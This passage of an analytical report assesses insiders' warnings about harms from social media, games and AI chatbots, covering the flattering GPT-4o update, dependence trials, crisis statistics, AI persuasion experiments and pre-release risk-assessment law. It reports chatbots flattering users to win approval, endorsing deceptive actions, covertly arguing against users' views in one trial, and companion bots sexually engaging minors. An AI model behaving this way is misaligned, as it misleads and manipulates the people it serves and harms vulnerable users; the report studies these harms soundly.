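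As a made-up example, suppose a user wants to quit a job in anger. A frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, and training pushes the model toward flattery although nobody asked for it.

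Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small number of users in a randomized comparison seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The system card had raised emotional reliance eight months before, but OpenAI's research on it was not yet part of the release process either.

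OpenAI relied on the quantitative results and began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, finishing the next day. By Sunday, the model's behavior had led OpenAI to change its instructions, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The testers were right that something was wrong, though they did not identify the mechanism and "slightly" was too mild. How much a company should trust its testers' unease depends on how often it is a false alarm. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it has not said how often testers felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. Their unease is a strong warning if they rarely feel it about good updates, but very weak evidence if they feel it about half of them.

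The users' verdict was misleading for a more predictable reason: people like flattery. In the Project Daisy trial, users said hiding likes would make Instagram better for them, even though it did not make them enjoy their feeds more. In both cases the company learned what people preferred and could easily have mistaken it for what was good for them.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when user metrics looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions. It also promised to test for sycophancy, add a trial phase for volunteers, and describe each update's known limitations more frankly.

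OpenAI also said it had not focused on people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, because it had not seen this as much even a year earlier. But Google's safety staff had warned about this use in 2022. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how many users the flattering version harmed during its few days in service.

### Dependence and loneliness

Four OpenAI researchers and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran one of the first long trials of chatbot use. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), they asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

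For the same amount of daily use, people who used the expressive voice ended up slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale. People who discussed personal topics were also slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics, though a little lonelier. These results do not fit the simplest version of the fear, that a warm voice and intimate conversation make people dependent.

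However, the trial's main comparison holds daily use constant, so it leaves out any harm that voice causes by keeping people talking for longer. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, and heavier users were more dependent.

Heavier users were also lonelier and saw less of other people. Critics are most likely to cite this result, but it is a correlation, even though the trial was randomized. Fang and colleagues assigned the type of chatbot, but participants decided how long to use it beyond the minimum, and people who are getting lonelier may talk to it more. Overall, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers acknowledge that the season or the holidays could have caused those changes.

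The participants were 40 years old on average, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot. They typically spent about five minutes a day on the task, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a companion affects a 15-year-old who spends three hours a night with it.

Other trials suggest that any relief is short-lived. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos did, but they mostly measured feelings just after a conversation. In trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged users to form a relationship with it. People could become attached to the chatbot, but a month of regular conversations did not detectably improve their mental or social health.

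OpenAI's staff were right that people would form bonds with the chatbot. It is still unclear whether those bonds displace friendships, and trials of this kind are least likely to recruit the heavy users who matter most.

### People in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people assume 800 million weekly users, the figure chief executive Sam Altman gave that month.

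| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These are internal measurements, and some people appear in more than one row. The numbers are large enough to justify a serious effort to make ChatGPT respond well. They are not evidence that it made anybody suicidal or psychotic, because any group of 800 million people includes many who are already ill.

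OpenAI's figure for suicide can be roughly compared with the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which found that about 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023. If each of them was planning suicide for about five and a half weeks of the year, 0.15% of adults would be doing so in any given week, the same as OpenAI's figure. The true duration is unknown, ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and not everyone confides in a chatbot. But OpenAI's figure is what one might see if ChatGPT had no effect, or if it harmed some people and helped others.

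Rare conditions are also hard to count. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 as showing signs of psychosis, those errors would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported. The software will also have missed some people who were ill. OpenAI acknowledges both problems and warns that its estimates may change significantly.

OpenAI may already have better evidence on whether chatbots cause these harms. It could compare how often users showed signs of mania or suicidal intent during the few days the flattering update was live with how often they did in the days before and after. The test would be imperfect because psychosis can take weeks to develop, but hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT in that period.

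OpenAI has published more about what its chatbot says than about what happens to people afterward. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the subject, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The people most attached to a chatbot presumably have the longest conversations, and OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It said it was working to keep them reliable.

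That month the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, saying that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In a case like this, the chat logs can show what the chatbot said, which is more than anyone could learn about most teenagers' use of Instagram, but they can't show whether he would have lived without ChatGPT.

### Flattering advice

Experiments give the warning about life advice better support. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then tested the effects of such answers in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. The flattered participants became more convinced that they were in the right and less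 willing to repair the relationship.

Participants also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The same pattern misled OpenAI in April, but this trial also measured the harm.

Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result on politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with a flattering chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain, and participants preferred it to one that disagreed with them.

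Both teams measured attitudes and intentions soon after a conversation. Someone who feels sure of being right at that point may still apologize the next day. Google's staff predicted worse health and a loss of agency, which are much larger claims. No trial has spent a year following people who rely on a chatbot's advice.

### Persuasion in experiments

In October 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might have strange results (quoted in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Three years later Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, wrote that superintelligent persuaders would win over a great many people at once, perhaps including him.

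The first half of Altman's forecast has come true for conversations in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how persuasively paid humans and several leading models argued for positions on British policy. Each person they tried to persuade rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

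| Human persuaders | Shift toward their position, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had helped to choose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could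 hardly tell them apart.

The AI could also get people to act. When participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on attitudes, or any effect on donations from either the AI or the humans.

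### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, people had agreed to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. Some people got one that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others got an ordinary chatbot, and some of these also had one openly persuasive conversation.

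Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The two studies are compatible, because the second result also depends on how often people talk about politics. If one participant in ten had raised the policy and shifted as much as people in the open conversation, and the rest had never mentioned it, the average shift would have been 0.036 SD, almost exactly the observed result. The chatbot may therefore have been persuasive in the few conversations where the policy came up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to discuss politics.

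Tadepalli goes further and argues that persuasive AI has had no visible effect outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This is a fair challenge to Musk's version of the forecast, which would be hard to miss if it came true, but it is weaker evidence against small effects. If 1% of 100 million users changed their minds about a policy, that would be a million people, and nobody would notice without a control group. A chatbot could also influence people more on questions they bring to it, such as which candidate to vote for, than on a policy they seldom discuss.

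### Scoring the warnings

| Warning | Mechanism | Direction | Size | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2022: life advice from AI harms well-being and agency | Supported for flattery | Supported for judgement in the short term, unresolved for health | Not forecast | Unresolved |
| Snap staff: My AI will say almost anything | Supported | Supported | Not forecast | Not specified |
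| Altman, 2023: superhuman persuasion | Not specified | Supported in text conversations | Much smaller than feared in ordinary use so far | Not specified |
| Meta staff, 2024–25: companions will have sexual conversations with minors | Supported | Supported | Unresolved | Supported |
| OpenAI staff, 2024: users may become attached and need people less | Attachment supported, no clear extra harm from voice | Unresolved | Not forecast | Unresolved for heavy users and teenagers |
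| OpenAI testers, 2025: the new GPT-4o feels off | Not identified | Supported | Understated | Not specified |
| OpenAI's advisers, 2026: erotic chat will cause dependence and reach minors | Supported for age checks | Unresolved for dependence | Not forecast | Minors' access likely |

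## Which predictions held up, and why

The table below compares 37 insider predictions about social media, phones, games and AI. "Yes" means later evidence supports the claim, and "partly" means it supports some of the claim. "Plausible" means the claim may well be right but lacks a firm check, and "open" means nobody has settled it. A dash means the insider made no usable claim. An internal warning is one that staff or commissioned researchers gave privately about a product already in use.

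The first 11 rows concern direct harms, the next 16 diffuse effects and the next 3 whole societies. The last 7 are reassurances. Brain tumors don't exactly fit as either a direct harm or a diffuse effect, but they appear with the diffuse effects because researchers can link them to phones only by comparing groups of people.

| Prediction | Source | Date | Type | Mechanism | Direction | Size | People |
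|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialing while driving is dangerous | Cooper, Motorola | Early 1960s | Launch forecast | Yes | Yes | Too low | Yes |
| Friend suggestions lead predators to children | Meta staff | 2019–20 | Internal measurement | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes |
| 13% of young teenagers get sexual advances in a week | Meta researchers | 2021 | Internal measurement | Yes | Yes | Plausible | Yes |
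| Quick Add helps predators find minors | Snap staff | 2021 | Internal warning | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Reports understate sextortion | Snap staff | 2022 | Internal measurement | Yes | Yes | Perhaps too high | – |
| Young children face sexual harm in virtual reality | Meta researchers | Before 2025 | Internal measurement | Plausible | Plausible | Open | Plausible |
| Voice chat should not be on by default | Epic staff | 2017 | Launch forecast | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
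| "Huge" numbers of players are wrongly charged | Epic staff | Before 2022 | Internal measurement | Yes | Yes | Plausible | Yes |
| Leaders resist safety measures that cut engagement | Former Roblox designer | 2024 | Public warning | Plausible | Yes | – | Yes |
| My AI will say almost anything | Snap staff | 2023 | Internal warning | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| AI companions will have sexual conversations with minors | Meta staff | 2024–25 | Launch forecast | Yes | Yes | Open | Yes |
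| Comparison on Instagram worsens girls' body image | Meta researchers | 2019–20 | Internal measurement | Yes | Partly | Open | Yes |
| Surgery filters will harm girls | Meta staff | 2019 | Launch forecast | Open | Open | – | Open |
| Hiding likes will help, but not much | Meta researchers | 2019 | Launch forecast | Yes | Partly | Right | – |
| Leaving Facebook improves mood | Meta researchers | 2019–20 | Internal measurement | Partly | Yes | Open | Open |
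| Unpredictable rewards and endless feeds weaken control | Harris, Google | 2013 | Internal warning | Partly | Yes | – | Partly |
| Technology destroys children's focus | Harris, Google | 2013 | Internal warning | Plausible | Partly | Too high | Open |
| YouTube pushes viewers to extremes | Chaslot, ex-Google | By 2018 | Public warning | Partly | Not for most | – | Partly |
| YouTube should not recommend borderline videos | Zunger, Google | By 2016 | Internal warning | Plausible | Yes | – | – |
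| Recommendations lead people to extremist groups | Facebook staff | 2016–19 | Internal measurement | Yes | Partly | Open | Open |
| Paid *FIFA* packs are gambling | EA insider | 2021 | Public warning | Yes | Plausible | – | – |
| Scheduled rewards harm players on a large scale | Blow, designer | 2007 | Public warning | Plausible | Not for most | Too high | Too broad |
| Phones may cause tumors | Carlo, industry program | 1999 | Internal warning | Open | Not found | Too high | Open |
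| Life advice from AI harms well-being and agency | Google staff | 2022 | Launch forecast | Partly | Partly | – | Open |
| Users may get attached to AI and need people less | OpenAI staff | 2024 | Launch forecast | Partly | Open | – | Open |
| The new GPT-4o feels off | OpenAI testers | 2025 | Launch forecast | – | Yes | Too low | – |
| Erotic chat will cause dependence and reach minors | OpenAI advisers | 2026 | Launch forecast | Partly | Open | – | Plausible |
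| Feed ranking rewards outrage and parties adapt | Facebook data scientists | 2018–19 | Internal measurement | Plausible | Plausible | – | Plausible |
| Feedback loops are destroying society | Palihapitiya, ex-Facebook | 2017 | Public warning | Open | Open | – | – |
| AI will be superhuman at persuasion | Altman, OpenAI | 2023 | Public warning | – | Yes, in text chats | Too high so far | – |
| Disappearing photos won't be used much for sexting | Spiegel, Snap | 2012 | Reassurance | No | No | Too low | – |
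| The new feed will improve well-being | Zuckerberg, Facebook | 2018 | Launch forecast | Open | Partly | – | – |
| Reminders and limits will let users manage their time | Meta, TikTok | From 2018 | Reassurance | Weak | Partly | Too high | Few used them |
| Educating drivers is enough | Phone companies | 2001 | Reassurance | Weak | No | Too high | – |
| Research will show that phones are safe | Wheeler, CTIA | 1993 | Reassurance | – | Yes so far | – | Open |
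| The evidence against violent games is weak | Games industry | 2005 | Reassurance | – | Yes for violent crime | Right | – |
| Teen mental health can't be linked to one app | Meta | 2026 | Reassurance | – | Open | – | Open |

Many of these entries are judgement calls, and several rows come from the same few companies and lawsuits, so any counts from the table are rough.

### Direct and diffuse harms

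Later evidence supports the direction of 10 of the 11 warnings about direct harms, and the other is plausible. It fully supports only 4 of the 16 claims about diffuse effects. Three more, made by Chaslot, Blow and Carlo, seem to have been wrong about most users, and the remaining nine are partly right or unsettled.

Whether a warning held up seems to depend more on the kind of harm than on how precisely the warning identified its cause. The warnings about direct harms held up, and most of them named a feature, such as Quick Add or voice chat. But staff also named the feature when they warned about surgery filters and erotic chat, and most of what they predicted in those cases is still unresolved.

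The extortion of boys for money fits this pattern worst. It is a direct harm, but no known insider predicted it, so the table has no row for it.

### Direction and size

Of the 30 predictions above the reassurances, 14 give no usable estimate of the size of the effect, and nobody has been able to check the estimate in another 6. Of the remaining 10, 3 were right or plausible, 5 were too high and 2 were too low. Two of the 3 that were right or plausible were counts of harm already under way. The third, that hiding likes would help only a little, is the clearest exception to the rule that insiders are poor at predicting the size of effects.

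Insiders did better at predicting mechanisms, and the evidence doesn't flatly contradict any that they proposed in those 30 rows. This is a limited success, because a mechanism can be real and do almost no harm.

Dean Eckles worked for Facebook as an employee or contractor from 2010 to 2017. In 2023, shortly before the first results of the 2020 election trials came out, Eckles posted guesses about the effect sizes online. One was that a chronological feed would cut time on Facebook by 8%. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023) reports that the actual cut was 21%. Eckles suspects that the decline compounded over three months, as people who posted less got fewer likes and so logged in even less.

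Eckles also guessed that the effects on polarization and other survey answers would be 0.02 standard deviations or smaller. Most of these guesses fell within the trials' margins of error, but a guess of zero usually would have too.

Academic experts make similar mistakes. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reanalyzed five studies in which 640 behavioral scientists had predicted experimental results. Three of the studies tested "nudges", small prompts meant to change what people do:

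| Experiment | Average prediction | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 53 nudges to exercise | 2.5 more gym visits a week | About one more every six weeks |
| 22 text-message prompts to get a flu vaccine | 4.5 more people per 100 | 2.1 more |
| 126 trials by US nudge units | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 points |

In all three studies, someone who predicted no effect every time would have made smaller errors than the scientists. Bowen suggests that forecasters concentrate on the treatment and forget everything else that affects behavior, such as work schedules and the weather. An insider who thinks about Instagram all day could easily make the same mistake when predicting how it affects a teenager's mood.

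DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) report more encouraging results in *Forecasting Social Science*. Across 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, forecasters overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the result. Forecasts can be too high and still rank effects correctly. If three treatments have effects of 1, 2 and 3 and an expert predicts 5, 10 and 15, the expert has ranked them correctly but would have made smaller errors by guessing zero for all three.

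Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. In a separate study, *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, people who called themselves experts were especially slow to accept new information that a treatment did not work. An insider's confidence therefore seems a poor reason to put more trust in their estimate of a harm's size.

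AI may be able to help predict how large a harm will be. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the plans of experiments whose results came out after the models' training data ended. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 SD across 862 results, compared with 0.082 SD for a guess based on the average of the other papers. But leaving Facebook improved mood by only 0.06 SD, so an error of 0.053 SD could make a harm that small look like none.

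### Claims about whole societies

None of the three claims about whole societies is fully settled. Palihapitiya's is too vague to test, and even trials of narrower claims have had conflicting results. Allcott and colleagues found that four weeks off Facebook before the 2018 midterms reduced political polarization, but a larger trial in 2020 found almost no effect on polarization.

Experts also find it hard to forecast social trends, even when they don't have to say what causes them. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a 2020 study that gave 86 teams of social scientists 39 months of American data on subjects such as polarization and life satisfaction. The teams' forecasts for the next year were on average no better than those of simple statistical models or the general public. In a second round, they predicted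 polarization less accurately than a straight line drawn through past data. The pandemic made that year unusually hard to forecast, but an insider who says that an app is changing society also has to know what would have happened without the app.

The claim that violent games cause violent crime fits this pattern worst. It concerned a whole society, and falling crime rates alone made a large effect unlikely. A claim about a whole society can be checked if it predicts a big change in something governments already count.

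### Reassurances about voluntary measures

The companies wrongly predicted that optional reminders would give users control of their time and that brochures would stop people from making phone calls while driving. These are only two cases, and voluntary limits did work in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, where people could not easily undo them. TikTok's prompt was on by default and still had little effect, so how easily people can dismiss a tool may matter more than whether it is voluntary.

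Reassurances that a harm did not exist, at least those about phones and cancer and about games and violent crime, have held up better than promises that reminders and brochures would work. The companies had little special knowledge of either supposed harm, but they could have tested their own reminders and brochures before making those promises.

### Why warnings about direct harms did better

Access to usage data only partly explains which predictions held up. Without such data, Epic's staff were right about voice chat in a mode that had not launched, and Cooper was right about mass-market car phones. Meta had answers from about 100,000 Instagram users but could not establish how the app affected girls' body image. Data helped mainly with counting events such as sexual advances and unwanted charges.

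Knowledge of a product's design is a better explanation of which predictions held up, though an incomplete one. Someone who knows how Snapchat's Quick Add works can trace how a stranger reaches a child. But that knowledge did not lead anyone to predict the extortion of boys, and Zuckerberg, who knew Facebook's feed as well as almost anyone, expected its 2018 change to improve people's lives.

Direct harms are easier to confirm, so the gap could also appear if insiders predicted both kinds of harm equally well. Suppose insiders are right 70% of the time about each kind, and researchers can settle 90% of claims about direct harms but only 30% of claims about diffuse ones. Evidence would then confirm 63 of every 100 warnings about direct harms and 21 of every 100 about diffuse harms. But it would also contradict 27 of every 100 warnings about direct harms, whereas it contradicts none of the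 11 in the table. If the warnings were independent, the chance of seeing no contradictions among 11 would be only about 3%.

Either insiders are better at predicting direct harms, or their mistaken warnings about such harms stayed private. Selective disclosure could easily have kept those mistakes out of view, since at least seven of the 11 warnings came out through government lawsuits. By contrast, Blow and Palihapitiya spoke in public, so their claims are on record whether or not they were right.

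Researchers could tell these explanations apart if they had a complete archive of one company's launch reviews, in which staff assess features before release. They would score every warning and every all-clear, then look equally hard for harm from every feature, using trials large enough to detect small changes in mood. If warnings about direct harms were no more accurate than the rest, disclosure and ease of measurement would explain the gap. If they were still more accurate, researchers could compare designers with colleagues from other departments, and forecasts made before a pilot with forecasts made after it. No technology company is known to have opened such an archive to outsiders. An easier option would be to ask staff to write down forecasts for trials already under way, as Eckles did.

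### False alarms in other industries

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) offers a comparison from environmental and health regulation. It collected case studies of hazards to the environment, workers and consumers, and examined when the first warnings came and what people did with them. In every case, nobody acted on the warnings in time. The agency also invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable examples emerged.

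Hansen and Tickner took up that question in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the second volume in 2013. They examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a false alarm as genuine only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

Only four cases qualified: the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976, warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the planting of extra corn in 1971 as a precaution against a crop disease. About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where critics had considered only part of the risk.

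These criteria are much stricter than the definition of a false alarm used for insiders. Although large studies had found no link, the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not qualify because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner also listed the link between mobile phones and cancer as uncertain, but evidence since 2013 has been more reassuring about ordinary use.

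Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the analysis labeled many uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

The 88 cases are ones that critics had complained about, not a sample of all warnings or regulations. So even if all 88 classifications are correct, we can't infer from four in 88 how often warnings turn out to be false. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards, but nobody drew a random sample of either.

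Their cases are more informative about how much harm precautions do. The restrictions on irradiated food did consumers little harm because good hygiene could achieve much the same result as irradiation. The swine flu campaign vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them died from the vaccination.

### Failing to foresee and failing to act

In the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the editors separate the date of the first credible warning from what the authorities did about it. The same comparison is possible for some of the technology companies:

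| Warning | First known internal warning | Main response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic: voice chat on by default | August 2017 | Off by default for minors, September 2022 | 5 years |
| Meta: friend suggestions and predators | June 2019 | Teen Accounts, 2024 | About 5 years |
| YouTube: recommending borderline videos | 2016 or earlier | Fewer recommendations, January 2019 | At least 2 years |
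| Facebook: boost for reshared posts | April 2019 | Removed for civic and health posts, spring 2020 | About 1 year |
| Snap: minors in Quick Add | May 2021 | Partial limits, January 2022 | 8 months |

In these cases somebody at the company had seen the problem, so better forecasting would have changed little. As far as anyone knows, insiders failed to foresee the extortion of boys. They also seem to have failed to foresee that the 2018 feed change would reward outrage, since no known insider warned of this before launch. In Myanmar, by contrast, Facebook failed to act on what outsiders had told it.

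OpenAI's flattering update falls somewhere between the two, because staff had discussed the risk but had no test for it.

Because we now know which warnings were right, we can easily judge executives too harshly for failing to act on them. They may have received many others that came to nothing. Whether they should have acted depends on how often such warnings were wrong and how much the company would have lost by acting. Epic's leaders have a weak defense on the second point, because their own researchers had told them the company would lose little by making voice chat opt-in.

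## Assessing AI companions and advisors before release

No law required Facebook in 2004 or Instagram in 2010 to produce a pre-deployment risk assessment, which is a written judgement of what harm a product may do, to whom and how often. The European Union, Britain and California have since passed laws that require something similar, and some of these laws cover chatbots. But none of them requires a company to estimate how many people its product will harm, so a company could comply with a warning as vague as many past ones.

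### What the law requires

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services pose to society. They must do this every year and before releasing any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. They must keep the supporting documents for three years and give them to regulators on request, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk*.

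The European Commission enforced the rule about new features against TikTok in 2024. That April TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain, which let users earn points and exchange them for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins for tipping creators. On April 17 the Commission, worried about addiction and minors, gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok did not, and on April 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it might suspend the rewards. Two days later the Commission noted that TikTok had suspended them voluntarily, according to its *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*. In August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards permanently but did not concede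 that it had broken the law, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*.

The Commission got TikTok to suspend its rewards feature within a week because a risk report was missing, whereas Epic took five years to act on its own staff's warning about voice chat. But nobody had to establish whether the rewards were addictive, and that will probably remain unknown now that TikTok has withdrawn them. It is unclear what the Commission would have done if TikTok had promptly submitted a thin report saying that the risk was low.

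A chatbot inside Instagram could count as a new feature under Article 34, but a separate companion app with two million users is too small to be covered.

Britain's Online Safety Act also covers smaller services, but a company has three months after launching a service to complete its children's risk assessment, according to the regulator Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act*. An assessment is required beforehand only for a significant change to an existing service. Children could therefore use a new app for almost three months before anyone had to write down the risks. Ofcom also admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT fall into a gray area under the Act, according to *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025). Ofcom published a discussion paper on AI companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), on November 24, the same day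 it reported that eight in ten British children use AI chatbots.

California's rules are the most specific. In September 2026 the state adopted Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents had sued OpenAI. From July 1, 2027, companies that let children use a companion chatbot must assess its risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified version. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) think the law's definition of a companion chatbot is broad enough to include some general-purpose chatbots.

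The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and illegal discrimination. A company must summarize any tests it has done for each, explain its methods and take reasonable steps against the risks it identifies. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a June draft also included how likely each harm was and how the risks differed by age, but the final list of contents includes neither.

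The assessment leaves out adults. Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and would affect "a reasonable child", which may exclude harm that only a depressed child would suffer. A slight fall in the mood of millions of teenagers would not count.

An earlier California law, SB 243, requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. But a rise in referrals could mean that a company's users are in more distress, that its software detects distress better, or that it has more users.

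### What system cards report

AI companies already publish a kind of risk assessment in their system cards. OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in its 2024 card for GPT-4o but did not say how common it was. Its GPT-5 card, from August 2025, included an automated test of flattery on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052 (lower is better). That October, OpenAI reported results from deliberately difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. Automated graders judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included automated tests for flattery and for encouraging users' delusions.

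These tests are useful for finding direct harms. If Snap's staff had posed as 13-year-olds and asked My AI a few dozen questions before launch, they would probably have found the answers a campaigner's colleague found afterward. But the tests measure what a chatbot says, and a good score can't show whether someone who talks to it for three hours every night stops seeing friends. The 3% failure rate comes from conversations OpenAI chose because they were hard, so it is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get a bad answer.

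### Forecasts and thresholds

Nearly half of the insider warnings in the historical record gave no usable estimate of how large the harm would be. An assessor could avoid this by having staff write down a forecast with a number, a group and a date, such as "With memory switched on, the share of users aged 18 to 24 who talk to the chatbot for more than two hours a day will rise from 4% to 6% by June 30." Anyone with the usage data could check this in July.

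Many of these numerical predictions will be wrong, since even experts tend to overestimate effects. But after 20 releases a company might learn that its staff typically predict three times the true effect, and adjust for it. The company should also record when staff expect no harm and when they have only vague worries. A log of testers' reactions to every earlier update would have helped OpenAI judge how seriously to take their unease about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

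The company should also decide before release what result would make it withdraw the feature, and who has the authority to do so. Technology companies have used such thresholds before, but to protect engagement, as TikTok allegedly did with its 60-minute prompt. A company could use one to limit harm instead, for example by committing to switch off a new voice if signs of suicidal intent were at least a quarter more common among people who had it than among similar people who did not. Such a rule is much harder to agree on after launch, when millions of people may like the voice. User ratings would be a poor basis for the threshold, because people tend to prefer a chatbot that flatters them.

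Frequent checking makes false alarms more likely. If a team checks the accumulating results 20 times and applies the usual 5% significance standard each time, it has about a 25% chance of a false alarm at some point even if the feature does nothing. Medical researchers deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each early check, and a company could do the same.

### Release in stages

Some of the best evidence on Facebook's early effects exists because the site happened to open to one group of colleges after another, which let researchers compare colleges that had it with those that did not yet. An AI company could create such a comparison on purpose. It could give a new feature to a random 1% of adult users and keep it from another random 1% for six months, even if everyone else gets it in the meantime. The trial by OpenAI and MIT could not show whether using ChatGPT made people less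 lonely, because it had no group without a chatbot.

The comparison group would still have the chatbot and lose only the feature, which also makes measurement easier, because a company detects signs of a crisis in what people type. A warmer voice might still make people more willing to mention suicidal thoughts, so recorded signs could rise even if no more people were suicidal. Giving both groups the same questionnaire would help show whether more people were suicidal or people were just more willing to say so. To judge the chatbot as a whole, researchers would need surveys or health records, because people without a chatbot would have no messages to check.

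A trial is the wrong way to test for a direct harm to children that staff expect. An adult tester could have found out in an afternoon whether Meta's companion bots would flirt with teenagers, without a trial that gave the bots to 10,000 of them.

### What a test can detect

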